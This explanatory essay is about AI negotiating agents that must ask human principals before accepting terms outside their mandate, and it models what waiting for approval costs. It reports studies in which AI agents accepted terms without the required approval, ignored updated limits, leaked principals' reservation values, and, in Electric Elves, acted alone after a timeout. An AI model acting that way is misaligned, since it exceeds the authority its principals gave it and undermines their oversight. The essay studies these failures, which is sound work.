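# Deals Lost and Gained When AI Negotiators Wait for Human Approval

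## What happens when an AI negotiator has to ask its principal?

An AI negotiator is a software agent, now usually built on a large language model, that bargains over price and other terms for a person or firm. Companies give these agents very different amounts of freedom. *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* (Revilla and Saenz, 2025) describes a progression from tools that only draft and advise, to systems that may settle terms within set limits, to systems that close whole deals. Walmart lets its system agree on replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin goods without human approval. At the shipping company Maersk, a human expert approves the final agreement.

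An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The principal sets the agent's mandate, which is the set of terms the agent may accept without asking. When the other side wants something outside the mandate, the agent has to stop and ask the principal. This is called a referral, though engineers usually call it an escalation.

Suppose a firm sells business software at a list price of $100,000 a year, and its AI agent may discount by up to 15%. At 2 p.m. a buyer offers to commit for three years in return for 18% off, and says the offer expires at 4 p.m. The agent cannot accept without approval from its principal, the firm. A sales director makes that decision for the firm.

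Suppose the firm would rather lose this customer than give a discount of more than 20% on a three-year contract. Then $80,000 a year is its reservation value, the worst terms it would accept rather than walk away. A contract at an 18% discount brings in $2,000 a year more than that, so the firm's surplus, its gain over having no deal, is $6,000 over the three years. A deal at a discount between 15% and 20% would therefore be good for the firm, but the agent has no authority to make it.

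One reason not to let the agent go to 20% on its own is that an agent that knows the number may reveal it to the other side. Keeping the number from the agent prevents this. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tested 17 language models on bargaining tasks with the same structure: a limit for automatic acceptance, an "ask me first" band and a reservation value. Depending on the model, the agents disclosed their principal's reservation value in 2% to 80% of episodes. Liu's scripted counterparty then offered exactly that value and held to it. A careful rule-based agent's share of the available surplus fell from 70% to zero when Liu added a single sentence disclosing that value. These are worst-case losses, because today's language models are less harsh than Liu's counterparty and often fail to exploit what they learn.

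### Where the two hours go

Before the buyer gets an answer, the agent must notice that 18% is outside its mandate and write a request, the director must see the request and decide, and the agent must act on the decision. The referral delay is the time from when the agent decides to ask until it can act on the answer.

An AI agent can notice almost instantly that it needs to ask its principal, but it sometimes fails to notice. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) gave ten models short scenarios about files, calendars, purchases and similar chores. When the instructions left the agent's authority unclear, every model chose to ask less often when carrying out the task than when judging a proposed action. One model's rate fell from 47.5% when judging to 4.2% when acting. When Pochampally gave three models a written rule to follow, they chose correctly between acting and asking 97% to 100%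 of the time.

AI negotiators can make mistakes even when a rule is as explicit as a 15% ceiling. Liu's agents had numerical limits in their instructions, but in 2% to 23% of episodes they accepted terms in the ask-first band, or handed over a protected document, without the approval they needed. Liu used open-weight models of at most 120 billion parameters, mostly with extended reasoning switched off or set low, and the strongest current systems may well do better. But an agent that follows a rule in a single decision is probably more likely to break it over ten turns of haggling.

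When its mandate doesn't cover a decision, the agent has to rely on its own estimate of whether it is right. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) shows that overconfident models then carry out decisions they should refer, while underconfident ones refer decisions they could handle. A missed referral causes no delay, but it leaves the firm with a contract it never authorised, and Revilla and Saenz point out that the firm is responsible for the software's mistakes.

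An agent can also write the request quickly, but the request's quality matters more than its speed. *GAIA* (Zhao and Li, 2025), an untested design for business negotiation by AI agents, lists what a request should contain: the state of the talks, what the agent knows and still lacks, the limit at stake, the options with their drawbacks, and an explicit request for a decision. In its worked example, an agent may discuss salaries of $80,000 to $100,000, and a candidate asks for $105,000. The agent pauses and offers the hiring manager three choices: hold at $100,000 and risk losing the candidate, seek a bigger budget, or resume a search that would delay hiring by two to four weeks. The software seller's request would be shorter, since the director needs little more than the customer's name, the three-year term, the 18% and the four o'clock deadline.

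Then the request has to reach a person who is busy with something else. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model this with one person whom several agents share. In each period the person has a fixed probability of being available and can answer at most one question. If the buyer's two hours are divided into eight quarter-hours and the director has a 25% chance of being free in each, the chance of missing all eight is 0.75 to the eighth power, or about 10%. If the chance of being free is only 10%, the chance of missing all eight rises to 43%. These figures understate the risk, because a director who is in a meeting now will probably still be in it fifteen minutes later. Other agents' questions also join the queue; Zhao and Li imagine a procurement team with 20 negotiations running at once.

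The time a person needs to decide depends on how much they already know. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) gives intervention times of 13.8 and 23.9 seconds for people working alongside a web-browsing agent, but they were at the screen and knew the task. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) separates "time to acknowledgment" from "time to competent control". These differ because a director who opens the message at ten to four may still have to recall who the customer is. A good summary from the agent shortens this delay, but it can also make approval too easy. *Agent Reliability Profiles* warns that if people approve requests without scrutiny, the agent is in practice more autonomous than the written policy allows. Sometimes the person deciding also has to ask someone else. In Zhao and Li's case, the bigger budget needs an executive's approval,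 so a second person has to see the request and decide.

An agent can act on its principal's answer in seconds, provided it works from the latest instruction. In some of Liu's episodes, the principal tightened the limit partway through, and 13% of the agreements that agents reached afterwards met the old limit but not the new one.

Suppose the agent sends its request at 2:01. The director comes out of a meeting at 3:30, reads the message and approves the discount at 3:36, and the agent sends the acceptance at once. The software accounts for almost none of the 95-minute delay. Some agents are slower, and *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 66% of the deployed agents in its survey may take minutes or longer to respond. Even so, a model ten times as fast would change the delay very little. AI speeds up noticing, writing and acting, and helps somewhat with deciding, but the agent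 still has to wait for the director's meeting to end.

While the agent waits, it can continue with whatever does not depend on the answer, as in the model by Wang and colleagues. The software seller's agent, for example, could check the contract wording. The agent also needs a default on silence, a rule for whether to accept, decline or keep talking if no answer comes in time. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) lets an agent ask a quick question with fixed options and a default that applies if the person does not reply. For cases at the edge of the agent's authority, the protocol instead has the agent abstain and a person take over. Separating the two makes sense because if the software seller's agent accepted 18% at 3:59 when nobody had replied, its mandate would in effect be 18% whenever the director was busy.

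### What a wait can cost

The most obvious risk of waiting is that the offer expires. The response window is the time during which the agent can still accept, and an exploding offer is one with a short window, after which the other side withdraws it. If the buyer means what it said, the firm loses nothing to expiry by answering at 3:59 but loses the $6,000 by answering at 4:01. Deadlines can be bluffs, though. In one of Liu's scripted tactics, the counterparty presented its offer as about to lapse but kept improving it.

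A rival may take the deal while the window is still open. The buyer could be talking to another vendor, which agrees to 18% at 2:40, and the firm learns of it only when the buyer refuses its acceptance. The key quantity in such cases is the withdrawal rate, the chance per unit of time that an open offer disappears without warning. Delay may do more harm when the buyer is an AI agent. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market in which AI agents bought from other AI agents, the buyers tended to take early proposals. *PriceBench* (2026), a later test of booking agents, puts the resulting advantage of speed over quality at 10 to 30 times, and requires a model to pass a check for this bias before anyone can measure its preferences. That result concerns who proposes first and comes from 2025 models. It applies most to an agent that must ask before it can quote a price, and less to one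 that already has an offer to accept.

Silence can also do damage. After ninety minutes without a reply, the buyer may conclude that the firm does not much want the contract or is looking for a better customer. The agent can prevent this by saying that it has passed the offer on and when it expects an answer. Zhao and Li go further and have the agent state its approved range. That is candid, but it tells the buyer where the agent's authority ends, and Liu's counterparty exploited such statements. However, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) note in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, with reference to the economist Thomas Schelling, that limited authority is an old way of standing firm in bargaining.

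The fourth cost is that a deal may be worth less if it closes late. If the contract has a fixed end date, starting a week late loses the firm about $1,600 of revenue at the 18% price. Wang and colleagues model this delay as a penalty for each period a task stays unfinished, with a higher penalty for urgent tasks. They rightly count the interruption and the person's time in answering separately, because both occur even if the buyer is perfectly patient.

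A deal that the director would have turned down belongs in none of these categories. Had the buyer asked for 25%, the firm would have been better off without the contract, whether the director said no at 2:05 or the offer ran out at four. Waiting loses something only if the principal would have said yes had the agent been able to get an answer at once. This distinction matters for reading almost any figure on lost deals, since a count of lapsed offers includes deals the principal would have refused. In a tenth of Liu's scenarios, no acceptable agreement existed and walking away was the right result. Reaching an agreement was also a poor sign that the agent had served its principal, since 48% of the 13,755 agreements the models reached breached at least one duty to the principal, by going past a limit, skipping an approval or revealing a confidence.

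### Permission and information

So far the agent has needed only the director's permission to go to 18%. It might instead have needed a fact, such as whether a three-year contract with a break clause after year one counts as a multi-year commitment. Pochampally treats the two as separate responses, since an agent can know every fact and still lack permission. *Human Tool* (2026) similarly distinguishes the information people hold from their authority over an agent's work.

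The difference matters for the clock because an agent can often find a fact by itself. The break clause may have come up in last year's contracts. In the model by Wang and colleagues, p is the chance that the records hold the answer and α the chance that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the chance that the next one succeeds is

pα(1 − α)^k / [1 − p + p(1 − α)^k].

If p and α are both one half, the first search has a 25% chance of success, the second about 17% and the third 10%. Each failure is evidence that the answer is not there, so at some point it is better for the agent to ask. It can also ask first, keep searching, and withdraw the question if it finds the fact. Searching can't get the agent permission unless the director has already written a rule that covers the case.

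The two kinds of question also need different answers. Pochampally replied to agents' questions with a plain "yes" and observed what they did next. Agents took the action after 117 of 120 simple requests for permission. They did so 75% of the time when they had mixed a request for permission with one for information, 65% when they had offered an alternative, and 33% when they had asked about timing. If a director replies only "yes" to a message that asks about both the discount and the break clause, the agent may have to ask again, and a second round could use up the remaining time.

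An AI negotiator may ask its principal for choices and information more often than for permission. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined why Claude Code, the company's programming agent, stops on its own. It stopped to have the user choose between approaches in 35% of cases, to request diagnostic information or test results in 21%, to clarify a vague request in 13%, and to get approval or confirmation before acting in 11%. Permission requests probably make up a larger share in negotiations with a price ceiling. But a firm that answers foreseeable questions before talks begin will have fewer to answer against a deadline.

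People in the field disagree about whether AI negotiators that must ask for approval can compete. Some think they will lose out to faster rivals. Workday's *AI Agents Are Rewriting the Rules of Negotiation* warns hesitant firms of a "structural speed disadvantage", and Oreskovic (2026), in *How to run a company*, quotes the technology chief of the betting firm DraftKings on exchanges between AI agents: "I can't insert humans into those loops." Others think a good mandate makes most questions unnecessary and leaves people only the few that need judgement. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued that competitive pressure gives little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI.

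## When is an answer worth waiting for?

The software seller's agent has to ask about an 18% discount because the firm set its ceiling at 15%. To judge whether that ceiling makes sense, the firm has to compare what it gains from the director's judgement with what it loses by waiting. In the example so far, every discount under 20% was good for the firm. In practice some customers need so much support that the firm loses money on them, and the director may recognise such a customer when the agent does not.

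### The break-even delay

Suppose an 18% deal gains the firm 100 with probability 0.8 and loses it 200 with probability 0.2. An agent that accepts every such offer at once earns 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 200 = 40 on average. A director who could always tell good deals from bad would accept only the good ones and earn 0.8 × 100 = 80 on average, provided the offers were still open when the director answered. If an offer stays open with probability s, asking the director earns 80 × s on average, which is more than accepting at once when s is above one half.

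The withdrawal rate turns this probability into a time. If offers disappear at a constant rate λ, the chance that one is still open after a delay t is e^(−λt), and the longest delay worth accepting is

t* = ln(value with the principal's answer ÷ value of accepting at once) ÷ λ.

At a withdrawal rate of 0.1 per hour, t* is ln(2)/0.1, or about 6.9 hours. With no other deadline, the offer would still be open after the 95-minute delay in the earlier example about 85% of the time, so asking would be worth about 68, compared with 40 for not asking.

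Real directors make mistakes. If the director approves every good deal but catches only half of the bad ones, the informed decision is worth 80 − 0.1 × 200 = 60. Asking is then worthwhile only if the offer has more than a two-thirds chance of surviving the wait, and the break-even delay falls to ln(1.5)/0.1, about 4.1 hours. If the director's time also costs the firm 5 per answer, asking has to bring in 45 rather than 40, and the break-even delay falls further, to 2.9 hours.

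The result depends heavily on how sure the agent can be, without asking, that the deal is good. The table varies only the chance that the deal is good. It uses the same invented gains, losses and withdrawal rate, and leaves out the cost of the director's time.

| Chance the deal is good | Value of accepting at once | Break-even delay if the director catches every bad deal | Break-even delay if the director catches half |
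|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 10 | 19.5 hours | 13.9 hours |
| 80% | 40 | 6.9 hours | 4.1 hours |
| 90% | 70 | 2.5 hours | 1.3 hours |
| 95% | 85 | 1.1 hours | 34 minutes |
| 99% | 97 | 12 minutes | 6 minutes |

A better agent makes waiting less attractive even if the director answers as fast as before. But when the chance of a good deal is below two thirds, accepting without asking loses money on average, so an agent acting alone does best to decline, which earns nothing. Asking the director then risks only a deal the firm would otherwise have turned down, plus the director's time, however long the answer takes.

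The withdrawal rate is usually the number a firm knows least about. If the rate is one per hour instead of 0.1, the 6.9 hours fall to 42 minutes.

### A deadline the agent can rely on

The buyer in the example set a four o'clock deadline. If the offer is certain to stand until then, the agent can ask the director at 2:01 and, if it has heard nothing by 3:59, do whatever it would have done at two. Let q be the chance that the director answers in time. Asking is then worth 80q + 40(1 − q), which is never less than 40, so the agent loses nothing by asking except the director's time. If that time is worth 5, a 12.5% chance of an answer is enough to justify asking.

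This holds only if the agent may accept at the last moment. If it must treat silence as a refusal, asking is worth 80q, which beats accepting at once only when the director answers more than half the time. The director in the earlier example has a 10% chance of being free in each quarter-hour, and so answers within two hours 57% of the time. Asking this director is worth about 63 if the agent may accept at 3:59 and about 46 if it may not. If the director answered only 40% of the time, asking would be worth 32 without the option to accept at 3:59, and the firm would do better to let the agent accept at once.

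The firm may still have good reason to treat silence as a no. A buyer who learns that silence means yes can send its worst offers on a Friday evening, and the chance of a good deal would then no longer be 80%.

The result is also weaker if the offer can be withdrawn without warning. If a rival might take the deal before four, at the same rate of 0.1 per hour, the offer has an 82% chance of lasting the two hours, and accepting at the last moment is worth 33 rather than 40. A bluffed deadline has the opposite effect because the offer stays open after the deadline passes.

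### Repeated referrals and lost deals

Small risks add up when an agent asks repeatedly. If the other side has a 95% chance of still being there after each referral, the chance that it is still there after five in a row is 0.95 to the fifth power, or about 77%. An agent that can foresee the five questions and put them in one message keeps the chance at 95%, if the director takes no longer to answer all five than to answer one.

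For a firm with many negotiations, the share of offers it loses by asking is

share of offers referred × share of those whose window closes before the answer × share of those the principal would have approved.

Suppose, for illustration, that the agent refers 20% of offers to its principal, 30% of those lapse before the principal answers, and the principal would have approved half of the lapsed ones. The share of all offers lost as wanted deals is then 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 3%. Out of 1,000 offers, the agent refers 200, 60 of those lapse, and the principal would have approved 30 of the 60.

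Each share must be calculated from the offers left after the previous step. A firm can't just use its usual approval rate, because offers with very short windows may be worse than average, since a short deadline is also a way to stop someone from checking. Losing 3% of offers doesn't mean losing 3% of profit either, because agents tend to refer the larger or stranger deals. The identity also counts only losses, so it leaves out any benefit from refusals. In the same illustration, the director answers 140 referrals in time and, at the same approval rate, refuses 70 of them.

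### Handing a decision over and taking it back

Computer scientists studied this problem long before language models. They called it adjustable autonomy, meaning that software varies how much it decides by itself, handing a decision to a person and sometimes taking it back. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe developed the fullest treatment, *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (2011), after their own software office assistant went wrong.

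The Electric Elves system gave each member of a research group at the University of Southern California a software agent called Friday, which rescheduled meetings, volunteered people for presentations and ordered lunch. In the first version, Friday learned from examples when to ask its user. After asking, it waited indefinitely for an answer, even while the other attendees sat in the meeting room. The researchers then added a five-minute time-out, after which Friday acted alone. One agent then cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its user had not replied. Another volunteered its user, Tambe, for a presentation he did not want to give. A third postponed the same meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time.

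Waiting forever and acting after five minutes both failed because neither took account of what was at stake. Scerri and colleagues replaced them with a plan for each decision, which they write as a short string. H(5)A means "ask the human, wait up to five minutes, then let the agent decide". The letter D stands for an action that buys time, such as postponing the meeting. The expected value of asking and then acting alone at time T is

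∫₀ᵀ P(t)[Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + P(no reply by T) × [Q_A(T) − W(T)],

where P(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, Q_H and Q_A are the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W is the cost of having waited that long. The agent works out this value for different plans and follows the best.

The researchers deduced from this that an agent should take a decision back when the expected cost of waiting longer exceeds the advantage of the human's judgement over its own. If the cost of waiting doesn't accelerate and the chance of a reply stays constant, an agent that was right to ask should keep waiting, however long it has already waited. The same is true if the offer has a constant withdrawal rate. After three hours of silence the prospects are the same as at the start, so a three-hour time-out gains nothing. A time-out becomes useful when a deadline approaches,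 or when the silence is a sign that the director has gone home.

Electric Elves users answered in five minutes on average at their workstations and in an hour on a handheld device, but they took about two days to decide whether to present at a research meeting. If the chance of a reply is constant at every moment, as the researchers assumed, and the withdrawal rate is 0.1 per hour, the answer arrives before the offer is withdrawn with probability 1/(1 + 0.1m), where m is the average reply time in hours. This probability is 99% for the workstation, 91% for the handheld and 17% for the two-day decision. With the invented deal values above, and a director who catches every bad deal, the agent should ask in the first two situations and accept at once in the last.

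The researchers' own estimates for Electric Elves show how much the plan matters. For a small meeting with the user in the office, deciding alone scored 14.8, asking and waiting indefinitely scored −277, and asking first, then deciding alone if no answer came, scored 41.9. For a large meeting with the user away from the department, asking first scored 14.6, the same as deciding alone.

Extra time helps most when a reply is neither very likely nor very unlikely. Another hour adds little if the director will almost certainly answer soon, and nothing if the director is on a flight. A negotiator can get more time by asking the buyer for an extension, but this part of the model applies poorly to negotiation. Friday's colleagues wanted the meeting to work, whereas a buyer may refuse the request or read it as a sign that the firm wants the deal.

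The revised system followed plans of this kind for ten users between June and December 2000 and monitored nearly 700 meetings. None of the earlier serious failures recurred, though agents sometimes asked a few minutes too early. Users could also forbid particular actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime, much as a principal sets a negotiator's mandate.

In simulations with 3 to 25 possible decision-makers, the best plan involved more than one transfer of control in 70% of cases. When delay did little harm, the agent usually did best to hand the decision to the most capable person and leave it with them. When delay did a lot of harm, the agent gave that person a short time to respond and then decided alone.

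The researchers also found that as delay became more harmful, the number of situations in which Friday asked first rose and then fell. When waiting did little harm, mistakes about attendance did little harm too, so Friday decided alone. When waiting was very harmful, Friday couldn't risk a slow reply and again decided alone, even though its judgement was poor. A negotiating agent that only maximises value may therefore not refer the most urgent large deals to a person, so a firm that wants a person to see them has to impose that as a rule. The researchers assumed that a human's answer is always correct, which favours asking. Their model also dates from a time when the human's judgement could be ten times as valuable as the software's. A current language model's judgement would often be closer to the human's, which would weaken the case for waiting.

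### What an interruption costs

The 5 charged for the director's time was a guess. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013; first presented in 1999) describes how a computer might estimate such a cost. The system assigns probabilities to what the user is doing, from browsing to attending a meeting, and averages the cost of an interruption over those possibilities. It then estimates how long the user would take to look at the message unprompted, and multiplies that time by the rate at which the delay loses value. An alert is worthwhile if this saving exceeds the cost of the interruption. By that measure, alerting a director who checks the approval queue every ten minutes gains very little. The paper gives the example of news about a competitive bidding situation, which can lose the user an opportunity if it is read late. It also adds up the value of several messages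 delivered in one alert, because the user is then interrupted only once, though for longer, and this is a further reason to combine referrals.

An agent can also hold its question until the director is free. *Principles of Bounded Deferral for Balancing Information Awareness with Interruption*, by Achloptas and Horvitz, calls this bounded deferral. The system waits for the person to become free, but interrupts if a time limit runs out first. In the paper's main case, the best time limit is the point at which the loss from further delay, per unit of time, rises to μc, where μ is the rate at which a busy person becomes free and c is the loss from interrupting. If the loss from delay never rises that high, the system should wait until the person is free.

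Suppose the director's meeting will end in fifteen minutes on average, and interrupting it costs 5. With 80 at stake and a withdrawal rate of 0.1 per hour, waiting for the meeting to end loses about 2, so the agent should wait. With 800 at stake, waiting loses about 20, so the agent should interrupt. If there is instead a firm deadline at four, nothing is lost before then, so the agent can hold the question for a while, but it must interrupt early enough for the director to decide.

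Achloptas and Horvitz recorded 4,803 busy spells among 113 Microsoft employees, and they lasted 43 seconds on average. Deferring a request until such a spell ends adds little delay. However, the employees were active at their desks, and the software classed them as busy from the program in use and from conversation in the office, so the average is a poor guide to the wait for a director in a ninety-minute meeting.

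An agent can also use two probability thresholds to choose between declining, asking and accepting. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) describes LookOut, a program that used such thresholds when it read email and offered to make appointments. LookOut did nothing when it estimated a low probability that the user wanted an appointment, asked when the probability was in a middle range, and went ahead when it was higher. If the software seller's offer has a 90% chance of surviving, the director catches every bad deal and asking costs 5, the agent should decline when the chance of a good deal is below about 6%, ask between 6% and 93%, and accept above that. If the offer's chance of surviving drops to 50%, the agent should ask only between 10% and 78%. A firm could write a mandate that lets the agent decide alone more often when offers are less likely to last, but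 it would be relying on the agent's own estimates of whether the deal is good and whether the offer will survive.

Recent work on language models treats the penalty for asking a question as partly under the agent's control. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) adds penalties based on how hard a request is to read and how little its answer is likely to help. An agent that pastes the whole email thread into its request incurs a larger penalty for the same question.

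### Which questions are worth asking

A negotiating agent may be unsure how much its user would like each of several possible deals. In 2015, Baarslag and Gerding showed in *Optimal Incremental Preference Elicitation during Negotiation* that this is a version of Pandora's problem, a puzzle from economics. In the puzzle, a player pays a fee to open each closed box, finds a prize of unknown value inside, and keeps only the best prize found. In a negotiation, the boxes are the possible deals, and opening one means asking the user what it is worth.

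The solution gives every unexamined deal an index z, which solves

∫ from z to ∞ of (x − z) dF(x) = c.

F describes the agent's beliefs about the payoff x from pursuing the deal, including the chance that the other side refuses it, and c is the cost of asking. The index is the sure payoff the agent would need to have already for asking to be only just worth c. The agent asks about the deal with the highest index, updates its best known option after each answer, and stops when no remaining index exceeds that option's payoff.

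In one example, an agent is buying software for Alice and the talks are almost over. Two offers are available: a risky one that could be worth anything from 0 to 1 to Alice, and a safe one worth between 0.4 and 0.6. A third offer would be worth 0.8 to 0.9, but the supplier has a 50% chance of rejecting it. Having no deal is worth 0.2, and each question to Alice subtracts 0.2 from the result. The indices are 0.37 for the risky offer, 0.30 for the safe one and 0.325 for the third. The agent should ask about the risky offer first, even though it has the same average value as the safe one, because Alice's answer could reveal a much higher value. If she values it above 0.325, the agent accepts it. Otherwise, the agent asks about the third offer and proposes it.

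Baarslag and Gerding let the agent propose or accept only deals whose value the user has confirmed, much like a firm that wants to approve everything. This rule leaves Alice worse off. The best plan for asking is worth about 0.35 to her on average, after a deduction for the questions. An agent with authority to take the safe offer without asking would get her 0.5 on average and never less than 0.4. Asking first isn't worthwhile because even that minimum is comfortably better than no deal, so no answer could make walking away the better choice.

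Baarslag and Gerding tested the index rule in 200 simulated negotiations, each with ten possible deals and a limited number of rounds. They scored outcomes on a scale where the best conceivable deal is worth 1, and each question lowered the agent's score. When that reduction was between 0.1 and 0.7, the index rule scored significantly higher than rules such as asking about everything or asking about the deal with the highest expected value. Once the reduction reached about 0.65, the agent did best by ending the talks without asking anything. That result also depends on the ban on unconfirmed deals.

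*The Value of Information in Automated Negotiation* (Baarslag and Kaisers, 2017) removed that restriction and allowed questions that only narrow the possibilities, such as "is this deal worth more than 0.75 to you?" The agent plans its sequence of proposals using what it already knows, then plans again for each answer the user might give. The value of the question is the average improvement across those answers, and the agent asks the question when this value exceeds the cost of asking. In the paper's example of a household trading energy with a neighbour, the agent knows the value of one proposal and is uncertain about another that looks better. If the known proposal is worth less than 0.625, the question has no value, because the agent would make its proposals in the same order whatever the answer.

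They ran the agent in three standard negotiation scenarios with ten rounds and 258 possible questions. It beat an agent that chose questions to reduce its uncertainty about the user as fast as possible, because much of what that agent learned concerned deals the other side would never accept. Its advantage over never asking was statistically significant when the deduction for each question was less than 6% of the best attainable result. Later work has improved how such agents represent preferences. *Automated Negotiation with Gaussian Process-based Utility Models*, by Leahu, Kaisers and Baarslag, uses a statistical method that can apply what one answer reveals to similar deals. *Querying User Preferences in Automated Negotiation*, by Magra, Baarslag and Spreij, returns to choosing the questions that most reduce uncertainty.

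Language models can apply the same principle without special training. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) had models estimate how likely each possible user intention was, simulate answers to a question, and ask it only if the expected improvement exceeded a fixed penalty for asking. Across guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and shopping, this method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. It did worst where the penalty was high, and in one test at the highest penalty it scored −0.96, when asking nothing would have scored zero. An agent facing a short deadline is in the same position, because every question puts the deal at risk.

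None of these question-asking models lets an offer lapse while the user thinks. The 2015 and 2017 models count rounds of bargaining, and a question uses up none of them. Dong and colleagues charge the same amount for every question. But the break-even rule shows how to add the delay. Asking pays when

value of the information > cost of the question + (1 − s) × value with the principal's answer.

In the software example with a 90% chance of survival and a director who catches every bad deal, the information is worth 40, the question costs 5 and the wait costs 8, so the agent should ask. At a 50% chance of survival, the wait costs 40, so the agent should not ask because the wait and the question together cost more than the information is worth.

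Information can also lose value while the offer stays open, because the agent keeps working on a wrong assumption. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) withheld a detail from AI agents doing office, programming and software-tool tasks, then supplied it at different points. In the tool tasks, the success rate was 0.40 when the agents never learned a missing goal. It was 0.78 when they learned it 10% of the way through, but only 0.50 at 30% and 0.39 at 70%. Information about which data to use stayed valuable until about halfway. When the agents could ask for themselves, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These tasks were not negotiations, and newer models may time their questions better. But a negotiator can't easily take back a concession,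 so an agent that doesn't know whether its principal cares more about price or contract length should ask before making its first offer.

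## Do slow replies make the other side walk away?

The withdrawal rate of 0.1 per hour in the software example was invented. Some of the best real evidence on how people react to slow replies comes from eBay. The slow repliers there were busy people rather than AI agents waiting for approval, but the other side was likewise left waiting for an answer to an offer.

eBay's Best Offer feature, introduced in 2005, lets a buyer propose less than the list price. The seller can accept, decline or make a counteroffer, and the buyer then has the same three choices. In 2012 and 2013, the period the data cover, each side could make up to three offers, and each offer lapsed after 48 hours. Backus, Blake and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Bargaining in the Field*, described the bargaining on more than 25 million listings and found that a third of negotiations ended in immediate agreement. Their data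 are public, and several later studies draw on them.

Fong and Waisman (2025), in *The Effects of Delay in Bargaining*, used the data to measure how a slow counteroffer affects the rest of the negotiation. They studied 7.5 million first counteroffers from sellers and 1.9 million from buyers. Roughly half of the counteroffers on each side came within about an hour and a half, but slow ones raised the average to 5.4 hours for sellers and 6.1 hours for buyers.

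### How to tell whether the delay is to blame

In a simple comparison, buyers were 20 percentage points more likely to decline when the seller took 24 hours to counter than when the seller took less than a minute. Delay may not explain all of this gap, because slow sellers may differ from fast ones in other ways. For example, a seller whose camera is in unusually good condition might be in no hurry and also hold out for more money. The researchers could not see the camera's condition, which buyers can see in the photographs.

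Fong and Waisman addressed this with an instrumental variable, something that affects the seller's delay but has no other connection to this buyer's answer. Their instrument was how long the same seller had taken to counter in the previous negotiation, with a different buyer over a different item. A seller who is rarely online this week replies slowly to everybody, and the current buyer knows nothing about the earlier negotiation. The method uses only the part of the delay that the earlier delay predicts. They treated the size of the seller's concession in the same way, because slow sellers might also concede less. They also controlled for lasting differences between individual buyers and sellers, the item's category and condition, the month, and the day of the week.

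This method would still give wrong results if a seller happened to value two successive items unusually highly and was slow over both for that reason. The results held when the earlier item came from a different category, when the parties exchanged no messages, and when neither had another negotiation under way. These checks make a hidden common cause less likely but can't rule one out. The method also needs an earlier negotiation, which was available for 93% of the sellers' counteroffers but only 42% of the buyers'. The findings on buyers' delay therefore describe people who bargain on eBay more than once.

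### What a slower seller loses

Kellogg Insight's *In Price Negotiations, Every Second Counts* (2026) summarises the paper's main result for a general audience, reporting that the likelihood of a sale falls by 4.4 percent when a seller takes twice as long as average to counter. The 4.4 percent is relative to the original likelihood. In the paper, 30% of the negotiations ended in a sale to the buyer involved, and the fall is 1.3 percentage points.

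Even 1.3 points is a little too high for a doubling of the delay. Fong and Waisman's equation uses the natural logarithm of the delay, and 1.3 points is the effect of raising that logarithm by one, or multiplying the delay by about 2.7. Doubling the delay raises the logarithm by only 0.69, which lowers the chance of a sale by 0.9 points, from 30% to about 29.1%. That is a 3% drop relative to the original chance. The table's other results are corrected the same way.

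| Result | Average | Change given for a "doubling" (points) | Change for an exact doubling (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seller is slower:** buyer accepts | 14.6% | −0.35 | −0.2 |
| Buyer counters | 26.3% | −1.7 | −1.1 |
| Buyer declines | 56.1% | +1.9 | +1.3 |
| Item sells to this buyer | 30.0% | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| **Buyer is slower:** seller accepts | 28.1% | +1.3 | +0.9 |
| Seller counters | 48.1% | −2.1 | −1.5 |
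| Seller declines | 22.7% | +0.7 | +0.5 |
| Item sells to this buyer | 47.8% | no clear change | no clear change |

"Declines" includes buyers and sellers who simply let the offer lapse.

When a slow seller did make the sale, the price was slightly higher relative to the buyer's first offer. Fong and Waisman estimate the gain at $0.74 on an average offer of about $121, or roughly 50 cents for an exact doubling of the seller's reply time. Some of this may not be a real gain for anyone. If delay mostly drives away the buyers who would have paid least, the average price rises even if none of the remaining buyers pays more. Even if the whole gain is real, most sellers lose more than they gain by replying slowly. The 0.9-point drop in the chance of a sale outweighs the extra 50 cents once selling to this buyer is worth over about $16 more to the seller than not selling to them. A seller who can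 easily find another buyer has less to lose.

These effects are small, but they are for a single doubling of the delay, and waiting for approval can double an AI negotiator's delay several times. If an agent could counter in one minute but waits 95 minutes for its director, its delay is 95 times as long. On Fong and Waisman's estimate, that lowers the chance of a sale by about six percentage points. They found almost the same effect when they looked only at delays under 5.4 hours, so the estimate doesn't depend on the very slow replies. It assumes that the logarithm fits the first few minutes well, though only 2.6% of sellers' counteroffers came within the first minute.

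If the logarithm is right, the withdrawal rate falls over time, whereas the break-even formula assumed it was constant. Suppose the chance of a sale is 30% at the typical delay of an hour and a half. The withdrawal rate would then be roughly 0.12 per hour over the first 95 minutes, close to the invented figure, but only about 0.006 per hour between 5.4 and 10.8 hours. Most of the damage from a slow counteroffer would come early. An agent that has already waited all afternoon would lose little more by waiting until evening, unless the offer is about to lapse.

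All of this applies only to replies that continue the bargaining. On eBay, if the director approves the buyer's own terms and the agent accepts within the response window, the deal is done, whatever the buyer's mood. The same is true for the software firm if the buyer keeps its word about four o'clock. But if the director tells the agent to offer 16% instead, the firm faces the loss seen on eBay. Slow replies are therefore less risky for a firm whose director usually says yes than for one whose director usually wants to haggle.

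### Why a slow buyer gets away with it

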